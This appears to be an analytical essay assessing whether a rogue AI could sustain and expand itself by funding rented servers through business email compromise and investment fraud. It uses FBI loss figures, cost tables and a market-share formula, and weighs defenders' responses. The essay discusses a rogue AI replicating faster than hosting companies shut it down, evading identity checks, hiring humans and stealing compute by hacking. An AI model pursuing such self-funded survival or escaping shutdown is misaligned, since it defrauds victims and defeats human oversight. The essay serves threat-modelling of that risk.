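| Eight H100s, rent only | $526 | 9.2 | 0.98 |
| Eight H100s, full estimated cost | $660 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Two H100s, full estimated cost | $170 | 28 | 3 |
| One A100, full estimated cost | $51 | 95 | 10 |
| One agent buying tokens for a large open-weight model | $18 | 269 | 29 |

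These are gross receipts. If frozen funds, launderers' fees and other expenses take half, every ratio halves, and the median scam without an AI link would pay for only half of a large server, though it would still pay for five machines with one A100 each.

The money from these scams already supports the people who ran them, and nobody knows whether the scams would earn anything if an AI replaced those people. Burns Koven adds that 76% of the AI-linked scams rank high on both daily revenue and number of transfers, so the $4,838 figure mostly reflects large operations and is a poor guide to what a newcomer would earn.

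### How many servers a share of the market pays for

For an AI with many copies, it is easier to start from the whole market:

N = s × M × k / c

N is the number of servers the AI can afford, s is its share of the fraud market, M is the market's size in reported losses per year, k is the fraction of the stolen money it keeps, and c is the yearly cost of one server.

BEC victims reported $3.05 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the reference server costs about $192,000 a year. If the AI steals an amount equal to 1% of those losses and keeps half of it, the number of servers it could pay for is N = 0.01 × $3.05 billion × 0.5 ÷ $192,000, or about 79.

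The 1% is a round number, not an estimate. To reach it, the AI would have to steal $30.5 million a year, which is about 248 thefts of average size, or nearly five a week. That is about as much as the FBI's total for AI-related BEC losses in 2025, which was $30.3 million across 135 complaints. Human gangs may have stolen more. The alleged $129 million scheme ran for more than a year and a half, so it took at most $86 million a year. However, its victims were companies around the world, while the FBI's figures cover mostly Americans.

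Here is what happens when one input changes and the others stay at their starting values:

| Input | Starting value | Other values | Servers (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share (s) | 1% (assumed) | 0.01% / 0.1% / 10% | 0.8 / 8 / 793 |
| Market size (M) | $3.05 billion, reported BEC | $7.2 billion, reported cryptocurrency investment fraud / $27.8 billion, the high estimate for pig-butchering | 188 / 724 |
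| Fraction kept (k) | 50% (assumed) | 4.2%, if a launderer takes 90% after typical freezes / 25% / 90% | 7 / 40 / 143 |
| Yearly cost (c) | $192,000, eight H100s | $760,000, eight B300s / $240,000, eight H100s at full cost / $19,000, one A100 at full cost | 20 / 63 / 802 |

The B300 is Nvidia's newer chip, which EconoTimes priced at $10.85 an hour in late November.

Doubling s, M or k doubles N, and doubling c halves it, so the inputs differ only in how uncertain they are. The values for M differ by a factor of about 9, those for k by about 21, and those for c by 40. The range for c mostly reflects the choice of machine, and 802 small machines couldn't run the same model as 79 large ones. The market share, s, matters most because it could be zero, which would make N zero whatever the other inputs were. No experiment has shown an AI winning any share of this market by itself.

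By the same formula, 0.0126% of reported BEC losses, or about one dollar in every 7,900, would pay for a single server. That is $384,000 a year, or roughly three thefts of average size. Half the proceeds of one average theft would cover the full cost of a machine with one A100 for more than three years. These low thresholds are the best reason to take the sufficiency claim seriously. But they assume that the AI can carry out a theft of average size, and the average is probably well above what a typical BEC thief gets.

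The cost of running an agent may also fall while server rents rise. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of model use fell 39% in a month when GPU rents rose. Qu and colleagues mention a model that, according to its developer, costs about one dollar an hour to run, or $8,760 a year. At that price, the income that pays for 79 servers would pay for about 1,700 agents.

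Under the same assumptions, a 1% share of some criminal markets would not pay for even one server. Ransomware victims reported $32 million in losses to the FBI in 2025, and 1% of that would pay for 0.8 of a server. The FBI warns that the loss figure is artificially low because some victims report no amount, so the real market could support more.

### Fraud against a leading company's budget

Fraud looks much smaller beside the budget of a leading AI company. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 for all kinds of crime totaled $20.9 billion, or 2.3% of that sum.

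This comparison sets one year of reported losses against almost two decades of spending. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. A year of reported losses would cover 30% of the payments due in those 12 months, or about 20% of an average year's payments up to 2030. Anthropic's computing bill will probably be higher, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside the total.

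No one could take all the money lost to that fraud. An AI that took 1% of all losses reported to the FBI and kept half would have $104 million a year, enough to pay for 544 reference servers or to cover Anthropic's payments for about 13 hours.

Unreported losses could change the first of these comparisons. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $148.2 billion is shaky, but it is more than twice what Anthropic owes for the year. Even if that estimate is right, a rogue AI that kept half its takings would need 94% of the market to match those payments.

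A rogue AI would need more than money to get that much computing. Anthropic typically secures capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. In the third quarter of 2026 it had to buy some at short notice, which it described in its filing as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year deals. The company mainly blamed this for an operating loss of $567 million. A rogue AI that rents from week to week could buy only the more expensive short-notice capacity, and one that tried to sign a contract for billions of dollars would face many questions about who it was.

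Fraud income therefore can't plausibly make a rogue AI the equal of a leading developer, but it could still pay for dozens or hundreds of servers.

### The four premises

The sufficiency claim, that fraud alone could pay for a rogue AI's survival and growth, depends on four premises:

1. The fraud market is large enough to cover the AI's costs.
2. An AI without human partners could win a share of that market.
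3. It could keep enough of the money and turn it into computing.
4. It could do this faster than people shut its copies down.

All four have to be true of the same AI at the same scale. Dividing the AI-linked scams' $4,838 a day by the $51 cost of a machine with one A100 gives 95 machines, but this breaks the rule because it combines the income of experienced gangs with the cost of running a small model that may be much worse at fraud.

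The evidence for the size of the market is strong. Reported BEC losses alone are about 16,000 times the yearly rent on the reference server, so no reasonable correction for frozen funds or exaggerated complaints could make the market too small to support one copy. If the AI keeps 50% of what it steals, as assumed, all reported BEC losses together would pay for about 7,900 servers, the most that market could support.

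The evidence that an AI could win a share of the market is much weaker. AI-written phishing emails got as many clicks as those written by human experts, and an AI persuaded more volunteers to install an app than human partners did. But nobody lost money in either trial, and the income figures come from frauds that people ran.

Income people earn with AI may be an early sign of income AI will earn alone. Programming went this way, and Qu and colleagues cite a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents produced with little human guidance. It is reasonable to expect the same for conversations with fraud victims, which are most of the work, but less so for the jobs that insiders say go to senior specialists, such as getting the victim to pay. An AI can also test a program thousands of times before anyone uses it, but it usually can't win back a victim who becomes suspicious.

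Direct evidence is lacking partly for ethical reasons, since no university would allow an experiment in which an AI took strangers' savings. We would therefore have little evidence of this ability even if current models had it. The lack of a demonstration shouldn't count very heavily against the claim, though it can't count in favour of it either.

Whether an AI could keep and spend the money depends on the type of payment. A cryptocurrency wallet needs no bank, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable one at the network level, but Burns Koven stresses that many cryptocurrencies can be frozen. Both can be right, because the company that issues a coin may be able to freeze the coins in a wallet it can't close. An AI could avoid some of these problems by paying people to help. Qu and colleagues describe a website, RentaHuman, where AI agents can already hire people for physical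 tasks. But someone willing to collect a parcel for an AI may refuse to open a bank account for it.

The last premise, that the AI could replace copies faster than people remove them, has the least evidence. Simulated programs have paid for and replaced their own servers, but nobody was trying to shut them down. Whether the AI could sustain itself depends heavily on how quickly people remove its copies. Suppose it earns $4,838 a day, keeps half ($2,419), and spends $5,000 to replace a server, including lost deposits and failed attempts. The half and the $5,000 are assumptions. If a server lasts ten days, the AI needs $1,026 a day for rent and replacement and has money left to grow. If a server lasts two days, it needs $3,026 a day and eventually runs out of money. It breaks even when a server lasts a little under three days. An AI that earned $518 a day and kept half couldn't pay the $526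 daily rent even if nobody removed it.

Air and colleagues warn that a spreading population of AI agents would have "no single off switch". But each hosting company can shut down its own servers, so the survival of copies on rented machines would depend on how quickly those companies recognised them and whether they told each other.

### Competition for the same victims

The formula uses a fixed market share, but the share depends on how many copies are competing for it. Suppose one copy earns ten times its running cost, and total income grows with the square root of the number of copies, so that four copies earn only twice as much as one. Then 25 copies would earn 50 times the cost of one copy, or twice what all 25 cost to run. A 26th copy would add only about as much income as it costs, so the AI would gain no profit by growing further. At 100 copies, running costs would equal the entire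 income. These figures are invented, and the square root is only one way crowding could work, but they show how an AI that is very profitable at first could still stay small.

The FBI's figures give a rough idea of whether fraud is crowded now. From 2023 to 2025, BEC complaints rose by 15% while reported losses rose by only 3%, so the average loss fell from about $137,100 to $123,000. Mild crowding could explain this fall, but so could better defences. Investment fraud shows no sign of crowding. Complaints rose by 84% in the same two years, and the average loss rose slightly, from $115,500 to $118,500. Changes in how many victims file complaints could have affected both trends.

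Investment fraud losses grew by $4.1 billion in those two years. The 79 servers in the worked example need $30.5 million, less than 1% of that growth, so dozens of copies probably wouldn't exhaust the supply of victims. Competition for victims would matter more if the copies tried the same trick on the same sort of people, as identical copies of one model might well do.

Human competitors are a more serious problem, because they can use the same models. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay on AI agents, imagines an open model that can cover its computing costs and make a modest profit when told to earn as much as it can. The essay points out that people would then have a strong incentive to launch huge numbers of such agents, and some might run scams. Each new agent would make it harder for the others to make money. In a market that anyone can enter, profits would probably fall until an additional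 agent brought in little more than it cost.

A rogue AI has one advantage in such a market: it can survive without making a profit. Suppose an agent costs $18 a day to run. A criminal with one agent wants to earn $100 a day and keeps 75% of what the agent steals, so it has to steal $157 a day. A rogue AI that keeps only 25%, because it has no trusted launderer, needs to steal just $72. But a criminal with 100 agents needs only $1 a day from each to earn the same wage, so each agent has to steal only about $25. The rogue AI could then match him only if it kept more than about 70% of its takings. All the figures except the $18 are invented, but the comparison shows that the AI has to save more on wages than it loses by having no trusted launderer, and a large human operation has hardly any wages per agent to save.

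The competition is already highly automated. Burns Koven reports that customers of Lighthouse, which sells phishing kits, created about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days. A newcomer that could send unlimited messages at almost no cost would only match its rivals.

This objection is weaker if the rogue AI is much more capable than anything criminals can get. An escaped private model might have that advantage, at least until similar models became public, but it would probably need more hardware. A model running on five reference servers would cost $960,000 a year. If it kept half of what it stole, it would need about 16 average BEC thefts a year instead of three, which still isn't many for a system with abilities no human criminal has.

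### Paying rent before the victims pay

Pig-butchering pays late, but the AI's bills begin on the first day.

To see how much money an AI would need at the start, suppose it runs on the reference server and holds 480 conversations at once. Each lasts 60 days, and one in 500 ends with a payment of $100,000, of which the AI keeps half. The average batch of 480 brings in $48,000 and costs $31,600 in rent, so the AI meets the break-even condition. But 38% of batches bring in nothing, so an AI that starts with only enough money for one batch has a 38% chance of shutting down before its first success. Starting with enough for three batches, which is 180 days of rent or roughly $95,000, reduces that chance to about 6%.

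The result is very sensitive to the success rate, which I have made up. At one success in 1,000 conversations, the AI would keep an average of $24,000 per batch, which is less than a batch costs, so it would lose money however large its reserves were. On the other hand, victims often pay in instalments, so some money might arrive well before day 60.

Buying tokens would greatly reduce the starting capital needed. At the earlier estimate of 28 cents per conversation per day, three batches of 480 conversations would cost about $24,000. Even that amount is hard to earn honestly. The blogging agent that earned $200 in a week would have had about $11 a day left after buying its tokens, so it would have needed more than six years to save that much.

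BEC can pay sooner, so it might supply the first money, but it usually requires access to a bank account. A human could also provide the starting money. For example, a developer might put $24,000 in an agent's wallet and then lose interest, leaving an AI that may later support itself through fraud, although fraud alone would not have funded it. The need for starting capital therefore limits which AIs could start, but it matters much less after an AI has had a few successes.

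### How defenders respond

More fraud brings more effort to stop it. According to the FBI, the US government set up a new Scam Center Strike Force in response to losses from cryptocurrency investment scams. One of its aims is to seize the American internet services and social media accounts that the scams use. The FBI's recovery team also now follows some payments beyond the first bank, to accounts that received the money next (the "second hop").

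So far the response has been small compared with the fraud. The FBI's warnings saved victims an estimated $226 million in 2025, about 3% of that year's reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud, while reported losses from all investment fraud rose by almost a third. Criminals have evidently kept ahead of the defenders for some time.

A small rogue AI might attract no particular response, because three thefts a year would be hard to notice among almost 25,000 BEC complaints. An AI responsible for 1% of BEC fraud would be more conspicuous, with about 248 victims and $30.5 million in losses a year. The FBI names two call-centre networks that investigators pursued in late 2025, with reported losses of more than $48.7 million and more than $40 million. At that rate, the losses attributed to the AI would exceed both figures within two years if investigators recognised that the thefts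 were connected.

If police knew an AI was behind the thefts, they would concentrate on the places where it rents its machines, since arrests wouldn't help. In the formula, freezing stolen money more effectively might reduce the fraction the AI keeps from 50% to 25%, which would cut its servers from 79 to 40. But if hosting companies and model providers stopped accepting customers they couldn't identify, the AI might be unable to buy any computing, however much it earned. Identity checks would inconvenience many honest customers, so companies may be reluctant to introduce them before an AI has caused serious harm.

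Banks and exchanges can also use AI to recognise fraudulent payments before they go out. Burns Koven recommends this, but says banks and exchanges need guidance on when to intervene, since customers don't like being told what to do with their own money. Without that guidance, thieves may improve faster than the banks.

### The case for a small survivor

Most of these objections apply to growth in the number of copies. A single copy needs only a tiny market share, doesn't compete with other copies, and gives the police little to notice. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-supporting agents could matter, as early computer viruses and networks of hijacked machines did. The remaining objections to a single copy are about whether it can complete a theft, get paid and find a host.

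Fraud also needn't provide all the money. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and note that most such agents depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, which makes them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules. Remote work under a false identity is another possibility. According to the FBI, North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people abroad to get remote IT jobs at companies that don't know who they are. An AI could in principle do similar work, but it would have to get through the interviews without the government help the North Koreans have.

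If an AI has other income, fraud only has to cover the difference. An AI that earns $29 a day from blogging and runs on a machine that costs $51 a day is $22 a day short, or about $8,000 a year. If it keeps half of what it steals, it has to steal about $16,000 a year, a small fraction of one average BEC theft.

Stolen computing would reduce the bill much further. If the AI steals half its machines, the average cost per server halves and the same income supports twice as many. If it steals all of them, c is close to zero and the formula stops being useful, because the number of copies depends on how many machines the AI can break into and keep control of.

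These alternatives make a self-sustaining AI more plausible, but they don't support the claim that fraud alone would be enough to sustain one. They also mean that stopping fraud wouldn't necessarily stop a rogue AI. An AI that can take the servers it needs by hacking has little reason to spend two months gaining a victim's trust to get money for them.
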